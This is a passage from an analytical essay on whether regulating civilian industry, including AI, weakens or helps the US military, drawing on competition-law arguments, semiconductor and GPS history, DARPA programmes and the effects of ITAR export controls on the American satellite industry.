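Supporters of the net-benefit argument think regulating the military's suppliers can help the military. The law professor Ganesh Sitaraman made this case about competition law in *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech* (2020), which predates the current generation of AI models. He was responding to technology executives who warned that breaking up their companies would help China.

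He argued that large American technology firms were not really competing with China on their country's behalf. Google had announced an AI centre in Beijing, Microsoft had built a version of Windows for the Chinese government, and Amazon was the second-largest cloud provider in China. He argued that under military-civil fusion, work with Chinese companies was likely to reach the Chinese military. He thought that if the market had many smaller firms, more of them could do without Chinese customers, and Beijing would have less leverage over the United States.

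Sitaraman also thought competition would produce more innovation, and he took an example from the legal scholar Tim Wu. In the 1980s Japan protected its large electronics firms, while the United States pursued IBM in a competition case that lasted more than a decade. IBM became cautious, and newer companies such as Microsoft and Apple had room to grow. The American industry prospered even though the government had constrained a leading computer firm. But the example compares only two countries, and they differed in much besides competition policy.

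Sitaraman's third argument concerned the defence industrial base. A government audit office had found that 67% of 183 major weapons contracts involved no competition. He feared that the Pentagon would become just as dependent on a few technology companies, which could then charge more and innovate less.

Some conservatives have reached similar conclusions. In the Heritage Foundation paper *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring*, Ellis and Frederick (2022) called the companies' security arguments self-serving and wanted Congress to encourage new competitors. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* traces how the industry used the same arguments against AI rules. A lobbying group to which Meta had given more than $85 million ran advertisements calling AI regulation "pro-China legislation". The companies' motives are a good reason to check their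 claims carefully, but don't make those claims false.

*The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), by Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, proposed that the government build its own data centres and models alongside private ones. It also proposed regulating AI firms somewhat like public utilities. One rule would keep chip makers, cloud providers and model developers from owning one another, so that a firm that controlled one layer could not squeeze out rivals in the next. Another would make them serve all customers on equal terms, and a third would limit foreign ownership.

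They saw dependence on a few suppliers as a danger in itself. A supplier can fail, or its owner can refuse to cooperate, as when Elon Musk withheld Starlink satellite service for a Ukrainian attack. The Pentagon faced a version of this problem in 2026. Kane and Chaudhry report that, until its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had authorised only one frontier AI vendor for its most highly classified networks. On 1 May it raised the number to eight. This supports the view that relying on one supplier is risky, but the Pentagon fixed that part of the problem through procurement, without needing new regulation of the industry.

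Government-built models would also fill the gap in the exemption argument, because public laboratories could train more powerful models for the armed forces if a law stopped private firms from doing so. Funding this work at sufficient scale would be difficult. The Energy Department requested $455 million for one large public AI programme, and Sitaraman and Pascal doubted that this would be enough even for its security work. They answered critics of the cost by citing the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which show that governments can carry out such projects when they are willing to spend on that scale.

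Critics also object to the timing of such reforms. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote in 2022 that breaking up large firms was "not an experiment to try" during a growing conflict with China. Sitaraman and Pascal replied that AT&T, the usual example of an innovative monopoly because of its Bell Labs, was heavily regulated. That shows that regulation and innovation can coexist, but not that a break-up during a technological race would be harmless.

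These proposals are mostly about market structure, and Sitaraman and Pascal say explicitly that they mean this by "regulation" when they criticise unregulated firms. Their case therefore has little bearing on whether a safety rule that delays a model would help the armed forces. The net-benefit argument for such rules relies on trust. Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the US AI Safety Institute, said that "safety enables trust, which enables adoption, which enables innovation". Kane and Chaudhry likewise think operators bypass systems they don't trust, and Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernise its testing, not abolish it. Civilian safety rules could help the military if they made commercial models more reliable or harder to steal. But a model that is safe for the public may still fail in combat, so the military would need its own tests.

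### Can one country regulate alone?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) addressed the race with China more directly in *AI Regulation and the China Question*, published on 17 September. He argued that American AI rules can make sense even before China adopts similar ones. No one would tell the United States to wait for China before limiting smoke from its power plants, because the limits protect Americans whatever China does. AI companies are already subject to fraud and libel laws, and it would be hard to argue that these should lapse until Chinese companies face the same. A new AI commission could extend that kind of law to other domestic harms.

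Sunstein supported such a commission if it protected against serious domestic risks without stifling desirable innovation or issuing rules that endanger American interests. He acknowledged that a badly designed rule could backfire, for instance if a measure against AI-enabled cyberattacks also held back the AI needed to defend against them.

Supporters of the race argument could accept all this and still oppose most AI rules, because they think those rules won't meet the second and third conditions. Sunstein shows that China's inaction is not by itself a reason to do nothing, but he doesn't estimate how much any rule would weaken the armed forces.

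Matt Reardon, replying under the essay, thought Sunstein had picked the easy cases. Reardon agreed that some rules are worthwhile whatever rivals do. But he said the current debate is about rules strict enough to make people feel secure against existential risk, and those rules directly affect the dual-use capabilities that countries are racing to build. Many people in the debate also assume that the winner takes all once AI passes some threshold, and that the same race carries a small chance of ruin for everyone. Pollution is different because its harm rises or falls a little with each ton.

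The reply identifies a limit to Sunstein's argument. A law against AI-generated libel and a cap on the size of training runs are both "AI regulation", but only the cap would hold back the most powerful models. But Reardon's point doesn't settle whether strict rules are a mistake. If the race could end in ruin for everyone, that would be a military danger too, and Reardon himself stressed how uncertain the effects are.

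### When the answer depends on the constraint

On an intermediate view, some constraints hurt the armed forces and others do not, so each should be assessed separately. A Carnegie Endowment commentary on competition law (2019), for example, argued that the government should punish abuses of market power but design remedies, especially break-ups, to protect national security. It also recommended that Congress hear from security experts before deciding.

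The most detailed example concerns open models. Their developers publish the weights, the numerical settings a model learns in training, so that anyone can run or modify it. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* examines proposals to restrict the release of open models through licences, export controls or liability rules. Supporters fear misuse by criminals or foreign states. CSIS argues that the debate has overlooked what the Pentagon might lose.

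Losing open models could reduce competition, because training large models is so expensive that the industry may consolidate, and open models give smaller firms something to build on. The military could also find it harder to change contractors. Its software will need retuning as conditions change, and a company that keeps its weights secret may be the only one able to do it. The Pentagon already worries about this with hardware. When buying a new assault aircraft, in a programme worth nearly $70 billion, the Army rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion lower because it did not provide enough of what the Army needed to maintain and modify the aircraft independently.

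CSIS also sees security benefits in open models. The Pentagon can run them on its own computers, and outside researchers can inspect the weights for flaws. Specialists can also adapt them to military tasks that large commercial developers ignore.

A defence exemption would preserve only some of these benefits. The government could require developers to hand over weights in secret, but it would lose the outside community that tests and improves them. However, publication also has a military drawback, since a rival's army can download an open model as easily as the Pentagon can. CSIS describes benefits that limits on release might remove, but does not measure them. It calls its evidence preliminary and asks the Pentagon to collect data on where it uses open models and what they save.

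CSIS and Sitaraman agree that the Pentagon needs several competing suppliers. Sitaraman wants regulation to create that competition, and CSIS worries that a different kind of regulation would reduce it. Both could be right, because stopping a cloud company from favouring its own models increases competition, while stopping a start-up from publishing its weights reduces it.

### Where the two camps disagree

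The Harvard students whose debate on American AI strategy appears in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* (March 2026) agreed that rapid development was important but not on whether it would make the country safer. The wider argument over constraint comes down to six disagreements:

1. How much do armed forces depend on civilian industry? Supporters of the spin-on thesis point to software, chips and AI models, while Gilli and Gilli point to stealth aircraft and submarines. A military can depend heavily on civilian firms for some capabilities and hardly at all for others.
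2. Did past restrictions on dual-use industries weaken the armed forces? The IBM case suggests that a constrained industry can flourish, but it concerns competition law and says nothing directly about military strength.
3. How well does China turn civilian technology into military power? Military-civil fusion may give its forces quick access to commercial AI, or they may face bottlenecks much like the Pentagon's.
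4. How much would a given rule slow civilian AI? A pause on training and a duty to publish test results could differ by many months, and people on both sides often argue about "regulation" without saying which they mean.
5. How much of a civilian delay reaches the armed forces? Those who stress bottlenecks expect the military's own procedures to absorb much of it. Their opponents expect those procedures to get faster, particularly in a war.
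6. What would rivals do? They might overtake a country that slowed down, or slow down themselves. If they depend on copying its models, they might simply have less to copy.

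## Dependence on civilian industry: semiconductors, GPS and DARPA

The computer chip is the best example of how far armed forces depend on civilian industry and how that dependence arose. The American military helped to start the chip industry and later became one of its minor customers, and sales figures show when that happened.

### From first customer to minor customer

Bell Laboratories invented the transistor in 1947, without military money, while looking for better switches and amplifiers for the telephone network. Slomovic (1988) notes in *Anteing Up*, a RAND paper on the government's role in microelectronics, that there is no evidence that military demand played a significant part. But the armed forces soon saw the transistor's value, because they relied on bulky, fragile vacuum tubes. A 1952 study found that tube problems kept 60% of the Navy's electronic equipment from working satisfactorily.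 In the later 1950s, military customers paid about twice as much per device as private ones. They also wanted parts that worked over a wider range of temperatures than germanium, the first transistor material, allowed, and this demand helped move the industry to silicon.

The integrated circuit, which combines many components on one piece of material, also came from private research. Each of the three services funded a different approach to miniature electronics in the 1950s, and none chose the one that succeeded. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first working circuit in 1958 without government funding, though apparently with military buyers in mind. Robert Noyce of Fairchild then worked out how to manufacture such circuits commercially.

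Government orders mattered more than government research. IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, decided not to use integrated circuits in its new 360 series of computers. In 1962 NASA chose them for the prototype of Apollo's guidance computer, and soon afterwards the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of the Minuteman II nuclear missile. According to Slomovic, those two decisions brought the circuits into large-scale production.

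Early orders are valuable in this industry because costs fall steeply with experience. For one type of memory chip in the 1970s, the price per bit dropped to 68% of its previous level each time total production doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by about 98%. A customer willing to pay high prices for the first batches makes later ones cheap for everybody. The Pentagon also wanted a second supplier for each part, which spread know-how between firms. Noyce, in *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, estimated that $2 million of initial government spending had led to about $100 million of R&D, most of it paid for by companies. His own firm sold to the military, so he had some reason to overestimate the effect of that spending.

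The economist John Tilton calculated the government's share of integrated circuit sales for each year, and Slomovic reproduces his figures. The last column is total US shipments minus government purchases.

| Year | Government share | Government purchases ($ million) | All other purchases ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 1 |
| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 6 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 22 |
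| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 70 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 130 |
| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 197 |

The figures for the first three years are estimates. The government figures also include NASA and several civilian agencies, so they overstate the Pentagon's share. They show that the military did not withdraw from the market. Government purchases doubled between 1965 and 1968, while other buyers' purchases grew ninefold.

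The government's share of purchases also fell for semiconductors as a whole, but more slowly, from 48% in 1960 to 12% in 1977. By the mid-1980s, military and aerospace uses made up 7% of sales, according to one estimate.

The Pentagon was a difficult customer for chipmakers as well as a small one. It wanted chips that could survive extreme temperatures and radiation, pass special reliability tests, and stay in production for as long as the weapon that used them, usually much longer than any commercial product lasted. Its orders were also hard to predict. Buying little needn't have made it dependent by itself, since paper suppliers don't neglect the Pentagon even though it buys a tiny share of the world's paper. In the 1970s chipmakers increasingly designed for the larger commercial market, and the chips in military systems fell further behind the best available.

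By 1992 the United States no longer had separate production facilities for military semiconductors. *DoD Silicon Investment Strategy* (1992), by the Department of Defense Advisory Group on Electron Devices, found that almost all the chips in defence equipment were commercial devices, some with superficial changes to production, packaging or testing. The specially qualified versions were often more than one generation behind the ordinary ones. The group concluded that nobody could make special defence chips that matched commercial ones in quality, reliability, performance and cost. It allowed for a few exceptions, such as the National Security Agency's chip plant and some work on radiation resistance.

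The history of integrated circuits is strong evidence that the military depends on civilian industry. The Pentagon at first bought almost all of them, but within thirty years it could not match commercial suppliers even if it paid for its own chips.

### An attempt to steer the industry

The Pentagon had tried to prevent this with its Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) programme, which ran through the 1980s and cost nearly $900 million. The programme aimed to close the gap between commercial chips and those in weapons. It paired defence contractors with commercial chipmakers, let each team choose its own technology, and made the teams report their problems and solutions to one another twice a year.

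All six contractors in the first main phase delivered working systems, though most were some months late. But by the spring of 1988 only one aircraft, the F-111D, was getting new circuit cards that used the chips. The contractors blamed weapons managers, who did not want to risk untried and expensive parts. White and colleagues trace that caution to the length of weapons programmes. If a weapon takes ten years to develop, a manager who wants up-to-date electronics must commit to chips that exist only as designs, and the Pentagon rewarded managers only for success.

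Of the six commercial firms that took part in VHSIC's opening studies, only Motorola remained by the second phase. Intel had refused to join and was about to release a commercial processor with more than a million transistors. White and colleagues judge that VHSIC at best slowed the growth of the gap.

The result was poor partly because the Pentagon restricted commercial use of the chips and of the methods for making them. It feared that the Soviet Union would copy VHSIC technology once it was on sale. The contractors, who had invested about $300 million of their own money, worried that Japanese firms would get ahead while the best American technology stayed in military systems. Some also argued that only commercial volumes would make the chips cheap enough for wide use. White and colleagues agree that secrecy severely limited how far the knowledge spread.

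A restriction on civilian use may therefore have hurt the military in this case. But Slomovic points out that firms outside the programme were developing similar chips on their own, with General Electric about a year behind. The restriction covered one set of designs, so the rest of the industry could still produce substitutes. Weapons managers were also reluctant to use the chips already available to them.

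### The 1987 warning

A more alarming problem appeared in the mid-1980s, when the American chip firms the Pentagon now depended on were losing the market to Japan. In *Defense Semiconductor Dependency* (1987), the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, argued that American forces relied on superior technology to defeat larger armies, and that this technology relied on electronics, which relied on semiconductors. Leadership in semiconductors came from high-volume production, which only the commercial market could support. The board expected that as American firms lost that market, the technology would soon move abroad along with the factories, and the Pentagon would have to depend on foreign suppliers.

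The American share of the market for dynamic memory chips, the hardest to make competitively, had dropped from nearly 100% to less than 5% in slightly over a decade, counting only firms that sold chips to others. Foreign plants made, or packaged and tested, up to several tens of percent of the chips in the newest weapons. The Pentagon could do little about this as a customer because it bought less than 10% of the world's semiconductors by value and about 3% by number.

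This is nearly the modern form of the spin-on thesis, and parts of it hold up well. Its weakest claim is that technological leadership follows volume production. The board acknowledged that American firms arguably still led in chip design, though their advantage was shrinking. It also accepted that buying particular parts abroad was "not a critical problem" as long as American firms could replace them in time, and it saw the danger in losing that ability.

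Some of this dependence had gone largely unnoticed. In 1988 Air Force Magazine's *The Uncertain Lifeline* relayed a newspaper report that one small German plant, thirty miles from the Czechoslovak border, made all the high-purity silicon for chips in thousands of American missile guidance systems. The Pentagon confirmed the report and said it was correcting the problem. A few bombs on that plant could have stalled missile production for months, even if the American chip industry was healthy.

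The board wanted the Pentagon to spend about $200 million a year on a manufacturing institute run by the chip companies. Brian McCarten of the Center for Defense Information, a research group in Washington, agreed that foreign dependence was dangerous but argued in *Breaking the Grip of High-Tech Imports* that the military should not lead the rescue. The board's proposal led to SEMATECH, a consortium founded in 1987 and funded jointly by its members and the government. It concentrated on short-term improvements to manufacturing, and above all on the firms that supplied chipmakers' equipment.

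The American chip industry recovered rather than collapsing as predicted. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the United States retook the lead from Japan in chip-making equipment in 1991 and in chips in 1992. By 1993 the American share of chip sales was 15% higher than a 1987 government projection.

SEMATECH's supporters took credit, and White and colleagues think it helped chipmakers and their suppliers work together and adopt new methods faster. Its critics said the real cause was American skill in designing specialised chips, while Japanese firms had concentrated on memory and then faced cheaper competition from South Korea and Taiwan. Both explanations could be true, and the timing alone doesn't show which mattered more. If the critics are right, the board was wrong to think that losing memory chips meant losing everything else.

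The American armed forces won the Gulf War in early 1991, even though the American chip industry was then close to its low point. The Advisory Group on Electron Devices warned against taking comfort from that, because much of the successful electronics dated from the 1960s and 1970s, when American leadership was clear. The warning is fair, but it also means that the state of the chip industry affects weapons only after many years. American firms were behind Japan in overall chip sales for about six years, less time than the Pentagon needed to develop a typical weapon. Losing the lead for that long could have little visible effect on the forces, but losing it for twenty years might be serious.

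The board blamed the decline mainly on investment and industrial structure. From 1970 to 1985 Japanese firms put about 35% of their sales into plant and equipment, against about 20% for American chip sellers, and they also spent a larger share of sales on R&D. They were large, diversified companies that could support their chip divisions through a recession. The board also mentioned trade barriers and alleged dumping, but thought that changes in those policies would not be enough. It did not list American safety or consumer rules on chips among the causes.

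It did observe that a six-month lag could be decisive in a market such as memory chips. Opponents of constraint could reasonably cite this, since a firm delayed six months by a rule might lose a whole generation of sales. The firm's loss would affect the military only if no other domestic supplier took its place.

The worry about chip supply has outlasted the rivalry with Japan. After the coronavirus pandemic disrupted supplies, the Defense Science Board's *Ensuring Microelectronics Superiority* examined ways to guarantee the Pentagon access to chips it could trust.

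### The Soviet comparison

The Soviet Union had an enormous military programme but a weak civilian market for electronics, and its chip industry lagged behind America's, which suggests that military demand alone cannot sustain a leading chip industry. In 1987 the Defense Science Board put Soviet production about five years behind American production. Soviet factories were making memory chips that held about 64,000 bits, while the best on sale in the West held about a million. Capacity quadrupled with each generation, and a new generation arrived about every two and a half years, so the Soviet chips were two generations, or about five years, behind.

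The contrast fits the view that chipmakers need large civilian sales, but the Soviet Union also had central planning, state factories without competitors, and a poorer economy. Western governments also restricted what it could buy. Any of these could have produced a five-year lag even with more civilian customers. The estimate of the lag also came from American advisers during the Cold War, in a document that argued for spending more on American chips.

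Japan, a second comparison, had a small military and huge sales of consumer electronics, and its firms caught up with American firms and passed them in several areas. The two countries suggest that civilian sales matter more than military orders to a mature chip industry. This claim is narrower than the spin-on thesis. Japan's lead in memory chips did not make it a military power, and its F-2 fighter, as Gilli and Gilli showed, was no better than the American aircraft it was based on.

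A five-year lag in chip production also doesn't necessarily mean a five-year lag in weapons. American weapons, too, used chips that were years out of date, so the Soviet army would have been five years behind in the field only if both countries took equally long to put a new chip into service. The Defense Science Board thought the American lead was considerable, and it may have been right, but production dates alone can't establish that.

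The Soviet comparison can help to show what happens to a military without a strong civilian industry behind it. But Soviet planners did not have a thriving civilian chip market to slow down with safety rules like those now under discussion for AI, so the comparison cannot show how much a testing requirement or a six-month delay would weaken such an industry.

### GPS: a military system with civilian receivers

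The Pentagon designed the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its own forces and launched the first satellite in 1978. A receiver works out its position by timing signals from several satellites. The satellites sent an encrypted, more precise signal for the military and a simpler one that anybody could use. Civilian companies began to build receivers for the simpler signal.

Those companies were soon ahead of the military. Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition, told a Senate subcommittee in May 1995 that the military's own portable receiver weighed 17 pounds, would have cost about $20,000 in full production, and was obsolete before it was ready. A commercial receiver from Trimble weighed about 7 pounds, cost about $2,000, and was as capable except that it couldn't receive the encrypted signal. The Pentagon bought several thousand of the Trimble receivers for ground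 forces in the 1991 Gulf War.

The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Dual Use Research Project Report* (1996) gives different prices, $34,000 for a military receiver and $1,300 for a commercial one, and adds that the military version would have taken about eighteen months to deliver. The two accounts may refer to different models or quantities, but in both the military version cost at least ten times as much.

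In 1990 the Pentagon had started adding deliberate errors to the civilian GPS signal so that an enemy could not use it to aim weapons accurately. Under this policy, called Selective Availability, a civilian receiver could be wrong by as much as about 100 metres. The errors also misled American troops in the desert, who were now carrying civilian receivers because there were too few military ones. The Pentagon switched Selective Availability off for the war and restored it afterwards.

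President Clinton permanently ended the deliberate degradation of the civilian GPS signal in May 2000. By then civilian users, from airlines to farmers, relied on GPS. They could remove much of the error with correction signals from ground stations, so the policy gave less protection than before. The Pentagon had also developed ways to deny the signal in a particular region and no longer needed to degrade it worldwide.

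Of these cases, Selective Availability comes closest to a real test of constraint. A government limited a civilian product for security reasons, and the limit hurt its own soldiers because they were using that product. The encrypted signal served as a defence exemption, but it was of little use to soldiers without receivers that could read it. The harm was easy to undo because the Pentagon controlled the satellites and could remove the errors whenever it wanted. A government that had stopped a firm from developing a product could not produce it so quickly.

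The policy does not seem to have held the industry back much. Selective Availability was still in force when Kaminski testified, and by then the military could buy a handheld receiver that weighed 4 pounds and cost less than $1,000. About 70% of the design of military receivers came from commercial technology, mostly processors and memory chips. Manufacturers had kept reducing the weight, price and power consumption of receivers while the government deliberately degraded the civilian signal, though a better signal might have brought them customers sooner.

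GPS also shows that a military can depend on civilian industry for only part of a system. No private company would have launched the satellites in the 1970s, but companies were much better than the Pentagon at making the handheld receivers that soldiers used.

Kaminski concluded from this that in a world market, potential adversaries would get the same commercial technology, so the advantage would go to whichever country put it into weapons first. Supporters of the spin-on thesis don't always mention this conclusion. Kaminski contrasted the Pentagon's fifteen-year acquisition cycle with three or four years for comparable commercial products.

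### Technology ahead of the market

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is the usual example of a government creating technology before there is a market for it. In 1969 it connected the first computers of the ARPANET, a network that broke messages into small packets and sent each one separately. Telephone companies had shown little interest in the idea. DARPA also paid researchers to develop the rules that let different networks exchange data, and the internet still uses them. Commercial traffic became important only in the 1990s.

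DARPA's record with AI was more mixed. From 1983 to 1993, its Strategic Computing programme spent about $1 billion on advanced chips, parallel computers and machine intelligence. DARPA promised the armed services practical demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The vehicle drove only slowly and over short distances. The programme helped research on parallel computing and speech recognition, but it fell far short of the general machine intelligence its planners had hoped for.

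DARPA returned to driverless vehicles with public races, which served Congress's goal of having a third of the Army's ground combat vehicles operate without crews by 2015. In the first race, in 2004, DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could finish a desert course of about 140 miles, but the best one covered less than eight. The next year, five vehicles finished a course of similar length, and in 2007 six completed a race through a mock town in traffic. Google then hired several of the leading competitors and began a driverless car project in 2009. The Army missed the 2015 target, and commercial firms took over most of the development.

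These examples weaken the claim that a military can only wait for what civilian industry offers, because the government paid for the early, unprofitable work on the internet and driverless cars. But the examples don't show that the government could replace a mature industry. DARPA's prize money was tiny compared with what companies later spent on driverless cars, and a network of research computers cost far less than a modern network.

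White and colleagues describe older cases that complicate the relationship further. In the 1930s the US Marines needed a boat that could land troops on a beach. They found one in New Orleans, where Andrew Higgins had designed a shallow-draft craft for alcohol smugglers in the Mississippi Delta. With a longer hull and a bow ramp, it became the standard American landing craft of the Second World War. This was spin-on, but it came from one small builder with limited commercial prospects and had little to do with American leadership in any civilian industry.

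Penicillin needed a much stronger push from the government. British scientists had recognised its promise in 1929, but drug companies hesitated to invest because it was hard to make in quantity and somebody might soon find a way to synthesise it. During the war, American officials coordinated the firms' research, paid for clinical testing and financed production plants for six companies. Output rose from practically nothing in October 1941 to 646 billion units in June 1945. White and colleagues doubt that large-scale production would have happened without both the companies' skills and the government's demand and money.

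They also describe a case in which civilian industry helped the military get around constraints on the military itself. Between the world wars, Congress was unwilling to pay for offensive weapons, and an agreement with the Navy kept Army aircraft within 500 nautical miles of the coast. The Army's air arm wanted long-range bombers, so it supported research on long-range cargo aircraft, which airlines and manufacturers also wanted. Development of the B-29 bomber was already well advanced when the United States entered World War II.

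### Measuring the flow

Case histories tend to favour successes. Two recent economic studies measure more systematically how military and civilian research affect each other, though each examines a different direction of influence.

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, found that a 10% rise in government-funded R&D brought roughly 5% more privately funded R&D in the same industry or firm. Private research in that industry also rose in other countries. They compared industries across OECD countries over time, and also individual French firms. Because governments may fund industries that are already growing, they used changes in defence R&D predicted from national military spending, which depends more on politics and war than on an industry's prospects.

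This measures spin-off broadly, as the effect of public funding on private research. It suggests that a government worried about a slowdown in a civilian industry could offset part of it by spending more on defence research in that industry. It doesn't measure how much the armed forces benefited in return.

The best evidence on this comes from *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024), which studied research awards from the US Air Force to small firms. In the conventional competitions, the Air Force named a specific product it wanted, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

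Evaluators scored every proposal, and proposals that scored above a cutoff won. Firms just above the cutoff should be much like firms just below it, so later differences between them probably result from winning. The main comparison covered 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award before.

Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of later winning a Pentagon contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points (the average chance was about 17%). It also raised the chance of attracting venture capital by 12 points and of getting a patent by 8.9 points. A conventional award had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, although it paid about $150,000, compared with about $50,000 for an open award. Its only clear effect was to make firms more likely to win further awards from the same programme.

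The Pentagon contracts in this study measure spin-on, since they bring firms with commercial technology into military work. The venture capital and patents measure commercial success after a military award, which is closer to spin-off. A single small award appears to have increased both. Anduril got its first government contract through such an award in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in further military contracts by the end of 2023, though it is an extreme example and most winners got nothing comparable.

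Howell and colleagues found that open competitions had positive effects even among firms that had previously applied to the conventional programme, so attracting younger firms with fewer ties to the military was probably not the only reason the competitions succeeded. Conventional awards also led to more patenting when the Air Force described what it wanted more broadly. Both findings suggest that the freedom to propose ideas was itself useful.

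A later contract may not be for the same technology as the award, and a contract doesn't prove that a product improved anything in the field. One of the researchers also worked for the Air Force. Still, the study is unusually good evidence that the Pentagon's own buying rules affect how much it gets from civilian firms, because all these firms faced the same civilian laws and the results differed with the kind of competition the Air Force ran.

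Patents offer another way to trace the flow. Slomovic quotes a 1977 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that defence-funded research on semiconductors had led to far fewer patents than commercial research, and that a smaller proportion of them had any commercial use. That fits the early history of the chip, when the military contributed more through its orders than through its laboratories. Citations between patents can add detail, because a civilian patent that cites a military one is some sign that its inventor built on the earlier work. But citations miss secret research and the skills that engineers carry from one job to another. They also miss the effect of military purchases, such as the orders for Apollo and Minuteman that changed the industry.

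The military does depend on civilian industry, at least for chips and GPS receivers, though military research can still run ahead of the market in other fields. But these cases don't properly test whether constraining civilian industry weakens the military. American chipmakers lost the memory market to Japanese competitors, and American safety rules played no part. VHSIC's secrecy and Selective Availability did restrict civilian users, but the Pentagon imposed both, and neither stopped other firms from improving their products. A proper test would need a case in which a government deliberately held back a civilian industry, and a record of what its armed forces had to do without as a result.

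## Restricted industries: satellites and drones

Satellites come closer to such a test. In 1999 the United States began regulating exports of all commercial satellites as munitions, and over the next fifteen years several official studies tried to measure the damage. Small drones are a second case. American aviation rules kept most businesses from flying them until 2014, and by then DJI, a company in Shenzhen, was already coming to dominate the world market.

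### How satellites became munitions

In 1995 and 1996, Chinese rockets failed while carrying American commercial satellites. After the 1996 crash, engineers from the satellite makers Loral and Hughes reviewed China's analysis of the failure with Chinese engineers. The Pentagon concluded that the review had very likely led China to the real fault. *Exploring the Effects of International Traffic in Arms Regulations Restrictions on Innovation* (Landry, 2010) reports that the companies paid $65 million in fines.

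Congress reacted by moving all satellites and their parts from the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods to the State Department's munitions list. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) govern that list. An exporter now needed a State Department licence to sell a satellite and a separate agreement to discuss technical matters with a foreign customer. A Pentagon monitor had to attend most of these discussions. Chao (2009) told Congress in *Written Testimony* that even a simple bolt counted as a munition, because the law covered every component.

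Congress said at the time that security should come before economics. Supporters expected the controls to keep rocket and satellite know-how from China. Critics predicted that foreign customers would buy elsewhere and small suppliers would leave the business, leaving the Pentagon with a weaker industry. In early 2013 Congress let the president reclassify satellites, and most commercial ones returned to the Commerce Department's list in 2014.

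### The fall in American sales

The Air Force Research Laboratory and Department of Commerce's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) has the fullest figures on the early years, drawn from market data and a compulsory survey of the industry. The first column covers 1996–98 for revenue and 1994–98 for satellites launched.

| US share of world market | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–06 |
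|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% | 79% | 65% |
| Geostationary ones only | 72% | 66% | 62% |

World revenue from making satellites was about $10 billion a year both before the change and in 2002–06, so American firms lost income as well as market share. Their combined revenue fell from an average of $6.6 billion a year to $4.2 billion.

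The American share was unusually high in the late 1990s, though, because American companies were then building most of the satellites for Iridium and Globalstar, two large networks in low orbit. Geostationary satellites, which stay above one spot on the equator, are the main export product and a fairer measure. The American share of these fell by 10 percentage points, about half as much as in the other two rows.

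The 202 companies in the survey blamed ITAR for $2.35 billion in lost sales from 2003 to 2006, or $588 million a year. The losses equalled about 1% of the industry's revenue but about 17% of the companies' foreign sales. Companies mostly blamed delay, and the State Department refused only about 1% of applications. The average wait for a technical agreement, which a company needed before it could begin technical talks or take part in bidding, rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006. A parts supplier quoted in Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) said that three months was too long to wait for a licence to export a connector when a typical filter project took 10 to 12 months.

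If American firms had kept 63% of the market, they would have earned about $2.2 billion more a year in 2002–06. The losses they reported were roughly a quarter of that. The comparison is crude, because the reported losses include services and ground equipment but leave out contracts that firms never tried to win. The companies that supplied the estimates also wanted looser rules.

The Aerospace Industries Association, the industry's lobby, gave a much higher figure. In a statement published by Space War, it estimated that manufacturers lost $21 billion in satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009, or about $1.9 billion a year. Attributing the entire fall in market share to the export rules gives a similar figure.

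A CSIS working group reported in 2008 that the controls were harming the industry, but it relied on the 2007 survey and produced no estimate of lost sales. The Commerce Department surveyed companies again for the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), and 3,780 organisations replied. They put their combined losses for 2009 to 2012 at $988 million to $2 billion, or roughly $250 million to $500 million a year. That is less than in the earlier survey, although far more organisations took part. Most of those reporting a loss put it below $2 million, but two each claimed more than $100 million.

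### Subsidy, a weak market and ITAR

Van Atta, Bittmann and colleagues (2008), in *Export Controls and the U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, were the main sceptics. For the Pentagon, they built a database of satellite sales and launches from 1995 to 2006 and found "little quantitative evidence" that export controls had hurt the big American satellite makers abroad. The American share of the geostationary market fell from 68% in 1995–99 to 58% in 2000–06, but so few satellites go up each year that the share swings widely, from 37% in 2005 to 75% in 2006, for example.

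They also looked for customers that had stopped buying American satellites. Telesat of Canada had bought fifteen satellites from American companies before 1999, then bought its next three from the European firm Astrium and cited export controls. It was the only major customer they could find that had permanently stopped buying from American companies. Arabsat also gave ITAR as its reason for not buying American satellites, but it had never bought one. Eutelsat had always bought from European companies.

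The change in the law also coincided with a worldwide slump. By the mid-2000s the average satellite could do about nine times as much as one launched in 1990, so operators needed fewer of them and factories stood idle. The European firms EADS and Alcatel had entered the market aggressively in the mid-1990s, before the law changed. European governments invested directly in the commercial side of their satellite makers, while the American government supported its firms only indirectly, through military and civil programmes. European manufacturers brought out three new basic satellite designs in 2002–06, a period when American manufacturers had brought out none since 1999.

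But European subsidies are hard to separate from American export rules, because some of the money may have been a response to those rules. Some American companies said that the European Space Agency had told European firms to find parts from outside the United States, and had paid to develop replacements for American ones. Foreign manufacturers advertised satellites as "ITAR-free". Van Atta and colleagues also warned that damage might not show up in sales figures until it was too late to repair, and they wanted looser controls.

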